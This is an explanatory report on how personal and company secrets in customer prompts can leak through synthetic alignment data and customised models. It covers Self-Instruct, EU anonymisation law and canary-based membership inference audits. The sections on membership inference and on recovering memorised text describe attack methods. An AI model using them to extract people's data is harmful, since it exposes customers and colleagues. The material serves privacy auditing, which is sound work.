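# Privacy leakage when customer prompts seed synthetic alignment data for customised models

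## How customer prompts become synthetic training data

Synthetic alignment data is machine-written text that developers use in place of real conversations to train a language model to follow instructions. Companies that adapt a model for one customer, product or field often produce this text from real user prompts, because these show what people in that field ask for. A real prompt used in this way is called a seed prompt. A model called the generator uses seed prompts to write new prompts, called synthetic instructions. The company then trains the customised model on these instructions. The privacy question is whether sensitive information in a seed prompt can pass through this process and reach someone who should not see it. Replacing real text with synthetic text does not rule this out, because the generator either receives the real text as input or has already been trained on it.

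### One prompt, from log to model

Intercom, a customer-support software company, runs an AI agent called Fin that answers questions on behalf of other businesses. According to the company's help centre (Doyle, 2025), Intercom trains the models behind Fin on logs of Fin's own conversations, after removing direct and indirect identifiers, and excludes conversations with human agents. VentureBeat reports that Intercom started with an open-weights model and trained it further on years of such data, and that Fin resolves two million queries a week.

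Intercom describes training on real, de-identified logs. A similar firm could instead use its logs to generate synthetic data and train the model on that. In a hypothetical example, the manager of a small clinic writes to a medical supplier's support assistant. She gives her name and account number, explains that an infusion pump failed while the building was shut for a mould inspection, and asks for a refund before the regulator visits on Friday.

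The firm stores the chat. A filter deletes the name and the account number but leaves the mould inspection and the regulator, because neither looks like an identifier. The generator uses the remaining text to write a new prompt, in which a clinic manager whose pump broke while the clinic was closed for mould asks for an urgent refund. A second filter removes duplicates and malformed text but keeps this prompt. An annotator writes a good answer that mentions the closure. The firm trains its model on the prompt and answer, then deploys the model. Months later, someone at another company asks the model for an example of a difficult refund case, and it describes a clinic that closed because of mould. The description contains no names, but anyone who knows the local clinics may recognise this one.

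Several annotators could have read about the mould before that last user did. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) separates the risk that annotators see sensitive prompts from the risk that the trained model memorises them and repeats them after deployment. The usual practice of keeping the dataset in-house doesn't prevent annotators from seeing the prompts.

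### What alignment training does with an instruction

Alignment training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects pairs of an instruction and a good answer, then adjusts the model's weights to make each answer more probable given its instruction. In preference training, the model produces several answers to one instruction and an annotator marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to score answers, and the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that score highly. Annotators ordinarily read the instructions used in both stages.

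In the supervised stage, the model often learns to write only the answers. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), for example, gave the prompt zero weight in the training loss. This means the model isn't directly trained to produce a rare phrase that appears only in the instruction, though the phrase still influences training as context. If the answer repeats the phrase, the model does learn to produce it. Excluding the prompt from the loss therefore gives little protection for support data, where answers often restate the customer's problem.

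### The Self-Instruct procedure

*Self-Instruct* is the template for much of this work. Wang and colleagues started with a pool of 175 tasks, each an instruction with one worked example, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, enlarge the pool in a loop:

1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six of them human-written and two from earlier rounds, and places them in the model's context as examples. The model continues with new instructions.
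2. The model decides whether a new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. It has 12 examples of classification and 19 of other tasks to go by.
3. The model fills in the task. Normally it writes an input and then the output. For classification it picks the label first and writes an input to match, because otherwise the inputs lean towards one label.
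4. Filters remove bad items. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one is below 0.7. (ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.) Simple rules discard instructions that are too long or too short, and outputs that merely repeat the input.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 that an early InstructGPT model reached after OpenAI had trained it on private user data. On that benchmark, at least, a developer could nearly match that model without using any customer's prompts. The reason to use customer prompts as seeds therefore has to be that they help fit a model to a particular field.

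Wang and colleagues wrote the 175 seeds with their labmates, so there was nobody's privacy to protect. If the seeds were customer prompts, six of the eight examples in every context would be real prompts, and with a pool of 175, any given seed would appear in about one context in 29. A larger pool would make each seed appear less often. The similarity filter is there for variety, so an instruction that repeats the mould inspection from the clinic's prompt in a new sentence can score far below the 0.7 cutoff and pass. The other two examples in each context are recycled synthetic instructions, so a detail that leaks into one instruction can return to the context later and spread to others, by which time it is hard to trace to the original seed.

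Wang and colleagues compared each generated instruction with its nearest seed and found that many had little overlap. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could easily miss a single rare detail, which takes up only a few words. They also checked the quality of a sample of 200 tasks, in which 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable answers. A firm that wants better answers may well hire annotators to write them, which would mean people reading the prompts again.

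### Three ways for a seed to enter the generator

*Self-Instruct* places seeds in the generator's context as examples. It does not change the generator's weights, so a customer's detail in a new instruction must have come from the eight examples in that context. A firm that logs each context can trace the detail back to its seed, if necessary through earlier generated instructions that were reused as examples.

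A firm can instead give the generator one seed prompt and ask it to rewrite the request in different words and with different names. Each synthetic instruction is then based on a single customer's prompt and is meant to stay close to it. The closer it stays, the more of the customer's circumstances it keeps.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that works in the opposite direction, from answers to instructions. A model writes an instruction that each human-written web document could answer, then selects the best pairs for training. Applied to a support archive, the same method would make the question synthetic but keep the real reply, word for word, as the training answer. This would be close to the worst arrangement for privacy, because the answer is the part the model learns to write.

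Fine-tuning puts the seeds into the generator's weights. The firm trains the generator on real prompts until it writes prompts like them, then draws as many samples as it wants without showing it any seeds. Yu and colleagues did this with Meta's LLaMA models, using 180,000 instructions from a public collection of real chats, and drew a million synthetic instructions from one of the resulting generators. Because the prompts themselves are the training target, training directly makes the generator more likely to output a rare phrase from one of them. Any seed can surface in any sample, and there is no log of contexts for tracing a sample back to its seeds. Yu and colleagues report that text generators can memorise and repeat their training examples when the training includes no formal privacy protection. They used such protection in their own training and saw no such leaks.

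### Who else uses the customised model

Who could see leaked data depends on who can use the finished model. OpenAI promises business customers that it won't share their custom models with anyone else, so a leak from such a model starts inside one company. It can still do harm there, for example if an employee's question about a disciplinary hearing resurfaces in a colleague's session. If the company puts the model on its public website, the leak can also reach people outside the company.

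Other products use what is learned from one customer to improve answers for others. When Intercom set out its plans for custom models, a web page for Fin promised that every resolved conversation would be a chance to improve answers "for your business, and for every business using Fin". Intercom later offered the models behind Fin to outside developers in *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*. If a customer's detail survived de-identification and training, someone at a competitor could therefore read it, though none of this is evidence that Fin leaks anything.

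According to a later page on the engine behind Fin, Intercom keeps existing customers out of the pool if they have a business associate agreement (the contract that US law requires for handling health data), have workspaces hosted in the EU or Australia, or had already been granted an opt-out. The invented clinic might be safe because of the first exclusion, but only if the supplier had signed such an agreement. The opt-out also belongs to the business that buys Fin, not to the customers who type messages to it.

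### What providers' terms permit

The large AI providers treat personal and business accounts differently. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Even then, if the user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people on personal plans until 8 October 2025 to decide whether the company could train on their chats. The company keeps the chats of users who agree for five years and other users' chats for 30 days. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company unlinks the chats from user IDs and filters or obscures sensitive data before use. Anthropic also reserves the right to use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for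 its safety team.

When the "Keep activity" setting for Google's Gemini assistant is off, Google does not train its AI models on future chats unless the user submits feedback. The October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* adds that the settings do not control the processing of chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services". That category appears broad enough to include synthetic text, although the notice doesn't mention it by name.

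Business accounts have the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) unless the organisation chooses to share it. Organisations that opt in can share API inputs and outputs, feedback and fine-tuning data with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out the same default for its commercial products, again with an exception for feedback.

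These defaults bind the provider but don't determine what a business using the provider's service does with its own users' prompts. Anthropic tells users that when it processes personal data on behalf of a commercial customer, that customer is the controller, the party that decides what happens to the data under data-protection law. It refers users to the customer's own policies. So a support firm can call a provider's API, keep the logs, seed a generator with them and train its own model, subject to its contracts and the law, without the provider breaking any of its promises. The terms that matter for the clinic manager are the supplier's and the support firm's, and she may not have read either.

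People may also read the prompts before any training starts. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and critique the replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told the site that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Later that month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

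The companies' published documents describe the practice. In early December 2026, OpenAI's help article on consumer data listed improving model performance as one reason staff and outside service providers may see user content, unless the user has opted out. Google says that reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and suggest better responses, and that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this gives little protection when the chat itself contains identifying details. Yu and colleagues found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text in about twelve thousand real prompts.

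The best argument for synthetic instructions is probably that annotators can review them instead of real ones, which is why Yu and colleagues propose them. But an annotator who reads a close rewrite of the clinic's prompt still learns about the mould inspection, unless the generation step kept it out.

### Terms for measuring and limiting leakage

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that points to a particular person, such as a name, phone number or account number. It is the easiest kind of sensitive content to search for. Text without PII can still identify someone to a reader who knows the circumstances, as the mould inspection does.

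A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was among the data used. The attacker already has the record, say the clinic's full prompt, and looks for a suspiciously close match in the synthetic dataset or an unusually high probability when the customised model processes the text. Membership itself can be secret, for example when the logs belong to a debt-advice line. A successful attack also shows that the output depends detectably on one person's record, so worse leaks may be possible.

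The attack gives each candidate record a score. To evaluate the attack, a tester runs it on prompts that seeded the data and on similar prompts that did not, then computes the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen seed scores higher than a randomly chosen non-seed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUC averages over all records, it can hide a serious problem. An attack that identifies 1% of the seeds with certainty and guesses on the other 99% has an AUC of about 0.505, which is barely better than guessing even though the leak is serious for customers whose prompts are in that 1%.

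Differential privacy (DP) limits such attacks in advance. A randomised procedure M, such as training a generator, satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both small, the generator is almost as likely to reveal any given detail about a mould inspection as it would have been if the clinic manager had never written in. The protection a particular ε gives depends partly on what counts as one record, and Yu and colleagues count a single prompt.

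Anything a firm computes from a DP output alone keeps the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. If the firm trains its generator with DP, the samples, the annotators' answers to them and the customised model are all protected without further noise, provided no later step uses the real prompts again. Yu and colleagues sort their synthetic instructions into clusters, which doesn't weaken the guarantee. To keep a realistic mix, they then count how many real prompts fall into each cluster. Because this step uses private data again, they add noise to the counts and include the privacy loss in the total guarantee. A firm that checks its synthetic prompts against the original logs and keeps the most lifelike ones also uses private data again. If it adds no noise at that step, the generator's guarantee no longer covers the final dataset.

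## Deciding what counts as a leak, and to whom

A firm must decide what counts as a leak before it can test its synthetic instructions for one. Statistical agencies have faced a similar problem for decades, because they publish data from censuses and surveys but must keep each person's answers confidential. Their methods make up a field called statistical disclosure control.

### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

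Statisticians who study privacy distinguish three types of disclosure. Identity disclosure means someone works out whose record they are looking at. Attribute disclosure means someone learns a new fact about a person from the data, even if they never find that person's record. Inferential disclosure means someone can guess a fact about a person more accurately with the data than without it.

In an invented prompt, a pharmacist named Maren Holt writes to the support assistant of a rota software company. She says she is the only night pharmacist at an island hospital, and asks how to block out Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday mornings for dialysis without her manager seeing the reason.

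Suppose a night pharmacist at an island hospital writes a prompt about keeping her dialysis sessions off the shared rota. If the generator copies her name into a synthetic instruction, every reader can identify her and learns that she is on dialysis. A filter for names would probably catch this. But if the filter removes only her name and the other details stay, her colleagues will still recognise her at once, although most readers won't.

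European privacy regulators, who work together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), count singling a person out as identification, even without a name. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, and that combination singles them out.

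Attribute disclosure can happen without anyone finding Holt's prompt. A colleague might ask the customised model to draft a note about the night pharmacist's absences on Tuesday mornings, and the draft might mention dialysis. The colleague already knew who the night pharmacist was, but would learn about the illness from the draft.

In a case of inferential disclosure, the synthetic data might contain only general instructions about hiding the reason for regular absences, many of which mention dialysis on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Holt's manager reads them, sees the same mornings blocked out in the rota and correctly guesses that she is on dialysis. But this is a common dialysis schedule, so the manager could have made the same guess from a medical website or from synthetic data generated without any information about Holt.

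In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed counting any such improvement in a guess as a disclosure. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful dataset can meet that standard. In her example, a reader knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The reader can then work out her height from a table of average heights, even if she isn't in the table. Differential privacy, which Dwork helped to invent, avoids the problem by comparing what a reader can learn with and without one person's record.

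For synthetic text, it makes sense to call a detail a disclosure if it was rare in the seed prompts and reappears in the synthetic data or the model's output because someone's prompt contained it. If the detail would have appeared even without that person's data, it is a phantom disclosure, and testers need a control group to tell the difference.

### Counting how many people share a detail

Minimum-count rules are among the simplest protections agencies use. An agency publishes a figure, say the number of dialysis patients in a district, only if enough people contribute to it. Thresholds between three and ten are common. A reader can sometimes recover a withheld figure by subtraction. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that a team made up of five of them costs €480,000. The sixth engineer therefore earns €70,000.

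A related rule, k-anonymity, applies to datasets with one row per person. Latanya Sweeney, who developed it with Pierangela Samarati in the late 1990s, had used the electoral roll to find the governor of Massachusetts in medical records without names, matching his date of birth, sex and postcode. Researchers call such columns quasi-identifiers. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. To achieve this, an agency makes the values coarser, for example by replacing a full date of birth with the year, and deletes rows that still stand out. With k set to 5, an attacker who knows someone's quasi-identifiers can narrow the search to five rows at best. If all five rows show the same diagnosis, the attacker still learns it. Later researchers therefore proposed l-diversity, which also requires a variety of sensitive values within each group.

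Free text has no fixed list of columns to protect. The quasi-identifiers in Holt's prompt are the night shift, the pharmacy and the island, and in the clinic manager's prompt they are a mould inspection and a closed building. Nobody could have listed these in advance. Almost every prompt is also unique as a whole, so a firm that applied k-anonymity literally would have to generalise the prompts until k of them matched, and might be left with "a user asks about a rota". People describe the same thing in different words too, and a program that counts phrases will count "my kidney sessions" and "dialysis" separately.

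The minimum count does carry over in a looser form. A firm can keep a detail only if it occurs in the prompts of at least k different people. The firm has to count those people in the seed data. Counts in the finished dataset can mislead, because a generator may write ten variants of Holt's request, and a search of the synthetic instructions would then find ten night pharmacists on dialysis where there was only one. Counting seed prompts could mislead too, since one user may ask the same question five times.

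Longer inputs make users easier to single out. The EDPB defines a record as all the data in a dataset known to relate to the same individual, and notes that larger records are more likely to be unique. A synthetic conversation based on a user's whole history can therefore single her out even if each prompt alone could have come from many people.

### Fully and partially synthetic data

The idea of publishing synthetic data in place of real data also comes from official statistics. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little proposed different versions of it in the *Journal of Official Statistics* in 1993. Rubin suggested treating everyone outside a survey's sample as missing data. The agency would fit a statistical model to the real answers, use it to fill in answers for everyone else, and publish several random samples from the filled-in population, so that analysts could see how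 much their results varied and allow for the extra uncertainty. Little suggested replacing only some values, such as the sensitive ones or those that make people easy to identify, and leaving the rest unchanged.

Statisticians now call the data produced by Rubin's proposal fully synthetic and the data produced by Little's partially synthetic. In a partially synthetic dataset, each row belongs to a real person and some of its values are true. An attacker who knows a few of the true values can look for the row and read the others. A fully synthetic dataset has no such row. The remaining risk is that the model fits an unusual respondent so closely that it produces a synthetic person with the same unusual combination of values.

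A close rewrite of one seed prompt resembles partially synthetic data, because one real person is behind it. Sampling from a generator trained on thousands of prompts is more like Rubin's proposal for fully synthetic data. Giving the generator several seeds at once, as *Self-Instruct* does, falls somewhere in between. The resemblance to Rubin's proposal gives only limited reassurance, because a language model has billions of parameters and can store whole phrases, whereas a statistical agency's model usually has few enough parameters for a statistician to inspect.

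Changing private details probably does less harm to the usefulness of alignment data than to that of survey data. An instruction about hiding the reason for an absence would likely train a model just as well if the generator changed dialysis to physiotherapy, whereas an economist who uses synthetic survey data needs the relationship between jobs and illnesses to be accurate.

### Secrets that belong to a company

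A fact can be secret even if it appears in many of a company's prompts. Suppose a furniture maker plans to close one of its factories in June and hasn't announced it. Its managers use an assistant to draft redundancy letters, end the lease and reroute deliveries, and 300 of their prompts mention the closure. A filter that removes facts found in only a few prompts would keep this one at any reasonable threshold. Removing names doesn't hide the closure, because it isn't about a named person. A guarantee that protects one employee at a time doesn't hide it either, since other employees' prompts still contain it, so the choice of the unit of privacy matters. Even if no prompt mentioned the closure, a model trained on all of them might associate the site with redundancies and an expiring lease.

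Agencies that publish business statistics have long dealt with something similar. They count companies, and they also check whether one company dominates a figure. Under the p% rule, an agency lists the companies' contributions to a total X from the largest, x₁, downwards, and withholds the total if

$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1 .$$

The second-largest company knows its own figure, x₂, and can subtract it from the total. The remainder overstates the largest company's figure by exactly the left-hand side. If that error is below p per cent of that figure, the total reveals too much.

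A supplier with many business customers could do the same, keeping a detail only if several customers mention it and no single customer makes most of the mentions. If all the seeds come from one customer, no detail can pass this test, so the supplier has to limit who uses the model. Even that may not be enough, because the furniture maker's own factory workers aren't supposed to know about the closure yet.

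Data-protection law does little for companies because it protects people, so companies have to rely on their contracts and on trade-secret law. Under the EU's 2016 directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in its field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A fact loses this status once a leak makes it generally known in the field, and deleting the model won't restore that status. A company that allowed a supplier to train shared models on its prompts might also struggle to show it had taken reasonable steps.

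### Possible attackers

Different people have access to different parts of the process:

- An annotator reads the synthetic instructions. The firm can prevent annotators from copying the dataset and can bind them to secrecy, but it can't make them forget what they have read.
- A recipient of the dataset holds all of it. This person can search it, compare near-duplicates and match it against other sources, with no time limit.
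- A user who can only query the customised model sees its replies to their own prompts. The firm can filter these replies and limit their number. The user can put what they already know about someone into a prompt and see what the model adds, or may come across a leak by accident.
- A holder of the model's weights can get around the filters and limits, and can calculate how probable the model considers any given text. If the customised model started from a public one, this person can also compare the two.

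An attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as their access. The EDPB lists colleagues, neighbours, partners, rogue employees, investigative journalists and cybercriminals among those a firm may have to consider, and cautions against relying on a lack of motivation. In one of its examples, a research institute leaves people who know the patients out of its assessment, reasoning that a leaked table of patient data is extremely unlikely to reach them. That reasoning fails for a model customised for a single employer, because its users are colleagues of the people who wrote the seed prompts. Holt's manager may learn more about her through an ordinary chat window than a stranger could with the model's weights.

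### When synthetic data are anonymous under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so it doesn't restrict a firm from sharing a synthetic dataset that the firm can show is anonymous. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. For data to count as anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it needn't be zero.

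Since 2014, EU regulators have assessed anonymity by three criteria: whether anyone can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about a person. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted new guidelines for public consultation, which restate the criteria as follows:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, this is the singling-out criterion under a new name.
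- No Linkage: nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. A specific inference concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful one could also affect that person's rights and interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge.

Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests, and need further analysis if they fail any of them. The rewritten prompt about the night pharmacist fails the first test because its combination of job and workplace belongs to a real person, and her colleagues can identify her from it. An invented combination that relates to no real person would pass that test, however unusual it was.

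The third criterion is probably the hardest to test. The EDPB warns that someone who knows a few things about a person can use them to query synthetic data, or prompt a model, and learn something new about them. It suggests checking whether such an inference depends on the person's data by generating the synthetic data twice, with and without that person's records. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about people in general, as the manager's guess about the dialysis schedule did. A firm with thousands of users can't rerun its generator for each of them, so it would have to test a sample.

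For the EDPB, an attack counts as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, and the dataset as a whole is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. An attack that exposes only 1% of the seeds would therefore matter legally, however low its AUC. But the attacker must also be able to tell which guesses are right. In the EDPB's example, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of the results is correct, and the data still pass. This could help synthetic text pass too, because it mixes real details with invented ones and a stranger can't tell them apart, although colleagues often can.

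### Recent rulings and proposed changes

A 2025 court case concerned free text much like customer prompts. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that personal opinions necessarily relate to their authors, and that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who can't identify anyone. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments. The parties withdrew the rest of the case in December 2025, but the EU's data protection supervisor regards the judgment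 as binding, according to LaCasse's *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*.

Seed prompts will rarely stop being personal data just because a firm sends them to annotators under codes. If the annotation company acts on the firm's behalf, the EDPB judges the data from the point of view of the firm, which can identify its own users. The campaign group EDRi's *When data relate to us* describes the SRB's dataset as unusual because the SRB had grouped and coded the comments to prevent singling out. By contrast, a support prompt often contains the writer's circumstances in full.

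Regulators have also considered text users type into search engines. EU competition rules require Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rivals. In a May 2026 letter, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), asked the European Commission to make clear that changes to the data must provide most of the protection, while contracts address only the remaining risk. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the final order in July required Alphabet to delete timestamps. The lawyer, Peter Craddock, argues that the EDPB held the Commission to a looser standard than it set for everyone else in its guidelines the same month. The EDPB warned that the measures might not be sufficient elsewhere.

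The competition rules require Alphabet to anonymise only the person who typed the query, but the GDPR still protects anyone named in it. A firm that uses customer prompts also has to consider the people named in them. When an employee asks an assistant how to handle a colleague's disciplinary hearing, the colleague has more to lose from a leak than the employee and may never have used the product.

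In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily be personal even if they could serve to identify someone. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor, the EDPS, urged lawmakers to reject the amendment (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposed changing the definition (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). In October the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament had not yet settled its position at that point, so firms should plan on the current definition.

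### When a model is anonymous

A model contains no rows to single out or link, so regulators use a different test for it. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) set two conditions for treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data and take account of the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

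The first condition concerns people who hold the weights, and the second concerns everyone who can use the model. A filter that blocks names in replies may help with the second condition, but it doesn't help with the first. Regulators may also expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Testing a model against known attacks gives a firm evidence only about those attacks. A firm that can't document effective measures may breach the GDPR's accountability rules.

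The opinion covers models trained on personal data, so a generator fine-tuned on real prompts clearly falls within it. Whether the customised model does too depends on the synthetic instructions. If they are anonymous, this stage of training adds no personal data to the model. If the night pharmacist is still recognisable in them, the training does add personal data, and the firm has to show that nobody can extract her data from the model.

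## Testing a synthetic dataset for leaked customer content

A firm could test a synthetic dataset by searching it for details from the seed prompts. If the search finds a customer's phone number, the generator may have copied it from that customer's prompt or made up a plausible number that happens to be theirs.

The firm needs an experiment to tell copying from coincidence. It gives the generator some records, holds back others of the same kind, and checks whether the synthetic data resemble the given records more than the withheld ones. The records can be artificial or real prompts.

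### Planting canaries

A tester creates many artificial records, called canaries, plants a random half of them in the seed data and keeps the rest as a control group. After generation, the tester runs a membership inference attack, which means trying to work out from the synthetic text which canaries were in the seed data.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, ran this test on Mistral-7B, an open-weights model with seven billion parameters. They used two public datasets: SST-2, with 43,296 excerpts from film reviews, and AG News, with 120,000 news articles. The procedure went as follows:

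1. They prepared 1,000 canaries and planted each with probability one half. In the main experiment, each planted canary appeared 12 times in the training data.
2. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the real records and the planted canaries, then generated as many synthetic records as there were real ones.
3. They counted how often each pair of adjacent words occurred in the synthetic text. From these counts they estimated how probable each canary's wording was, adding one to every count so that a single missing pair didn't reduce the estimate to zero.
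4. They repeated the fine-tuning, generation and counting with four reference models. Each canary was in the training data of two of these models and absent from the other two.
5. They divided each canary's probability under the audited dataset by its average probability under the four reference datasets.

For a canary c, the score in the last step is

$$\beta(c)=\frac{P_{\text{audited}}(c)}{\tfrac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}P_{\text{ref},j}(c)} .$$

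A high score suggests that the generator received the canary. Without the division, canaries made of common words would score highly even if no one had planted them.

The attacker in this test sees the audited generator's output but never the generator itself. Meeus and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the real training data, the training procedure, the generation prompt and the sampling settings, because the reference models require all of them. An outsider who finds the dataset online would rarely know this much, but a firm that audits itself does, so it can use the test to estimate what a very well-informed attacker could achieve.

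The table gives the AUCs. For comparison, Meeus and colleagues attacked the generator directly, using the probabilities it assigned to each canary. They also tried two simpler attacks on the synthetic text. One looked for records that shared many words with a canary, and the other looked for records with a similar meaning.

| Canaries | Direct attack on the model | Word pairs | Shared words | Similar meaning |
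|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, real reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| SST-2, unusual machine-written text | 0.999 | 0.620–0.682 | 0.547–0.552 | 0.530–0.539 |
| AG News, real articles | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| AG News, unusual machine-written text | 0.996–0.999 | 0.654–0.672 | 0.552–0.560 | 0.506–0.525 |

The best attack on the synthetic text scored 0.74 for the film reviews and 0.68 for the news, well above guessing but far below the direct attack. With false alarms limited to 1% of the absent canaries, the word-pair attack found about 10% of the planted reviews and 5% of the planted articles.

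Meeus and colleagues also varied the number of copies of each canary. The attack on the synthetic text did about as well with 16 copies as the direct attack did with one or two, so a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be about as exposed through the synthetic text. This might seem reassuring for someone like the clinic manager, who mentioned her mould inspection only once.

However, later work shows that a single appearance can be enough for an attack to detect a record. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model without DP on real records that each appeared only once. Their best attack on unusual records reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of four datasets. These figures are inflated because they picked the best of 32 measures after seeing the results, but an attack that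 chose its measures without seeing the test data still reached 0.76 to 0.79. Their datasets had between 604 and 5,102 records, so each record probably influenced the generator more than in the larger datasets that Meeus and colleagues used. A dataset of one company's prompts may well be closer to this smaller size.

### What makes a good canary

Testers who attack a model directly usually prefer strange canaries, such as random words. These have high perplexity, meaning that a language model gives them a low probability. The model can't predict them from general patterns, so it has to memorise them individually, and testers can then check whether it gives them a suspiciously high probability.

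Canaries made of unusual text, such as random words, work badly when the tester sees only synthetic text. A generator asked for a positive film review will almost never write a string of random words, even if it has memorised one. Meeus and colleagues found that as the perplexity of the canaries rose, attacks on the model itself kept improving, while attacks on the synthetic text fell towards random guessing.

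Their solution was a canary with a familiar opening and an unusual ending. The generator often writes openings like those in its training data and may then continue into the memorised ending. Traces of that ending are easier to recognise because it is unusual. For a medical supplier, a canary might start with an ordinary complaint about a broken infusion pump and then explain that the clinic had to close because a heron was nesting in the lift shaft.

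Meeus and colleagues tested the design by varying the length of the familiar opening while keeping the overall perplexity the same. On both datasets, the best canary combined the two kinds of text. For the film reviews, the AUC was 0.673 with no familiar opening, 0.760 with a 30-word opening and 0.741 when the entire canary was real text. For the news articles, the best AUC was 0.716, with a 20-word opening, compared with 0.692 with none and 0.676 for real text. However, the advantage over real text on the film reviews is small enough to be chance, and a 10-word opening on the news articles did worse than none.

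An annotator reading the synthetic film reviews would probably not have noticed any trace of the canaries. A 50-word canary contains 49 pairs of adjacent words. On average, 29.6 of its distinct pairs appeared somewhere in the reviews if the generator had received the canary, and 28.0 if it hadn't. Sequences of eight words almost never appeared in either case. Even for the canary that the attack identified most confidently, the longest passage that reappeared was 52 of its 296 characters. An AUC of 0.74 therefore shows that the text depends on individual records, but not that a reader would learn private information from it.

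A more capable attacker may be able to recover text from such traces. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron. They planted 3,000 canaries, ten times each in their main experiment, and generated 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic emails and measured the probability it assigned to each canary. This attack was much stronger than counting word pairs, probably because a language model can combine many small changes in wording and topic.

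Mitchell and colleagues also gave the second model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each canary and had it write the next ten. It reproduced the endings of planted canaries, sometimes with small errors, more often than those of held-back canaries. Someone who has only a synthetic dataset and knows how a customer's message begins might be able to recover part of the rest. The risk is probably lower for a message that appears only once, because this experiment used ten copies.

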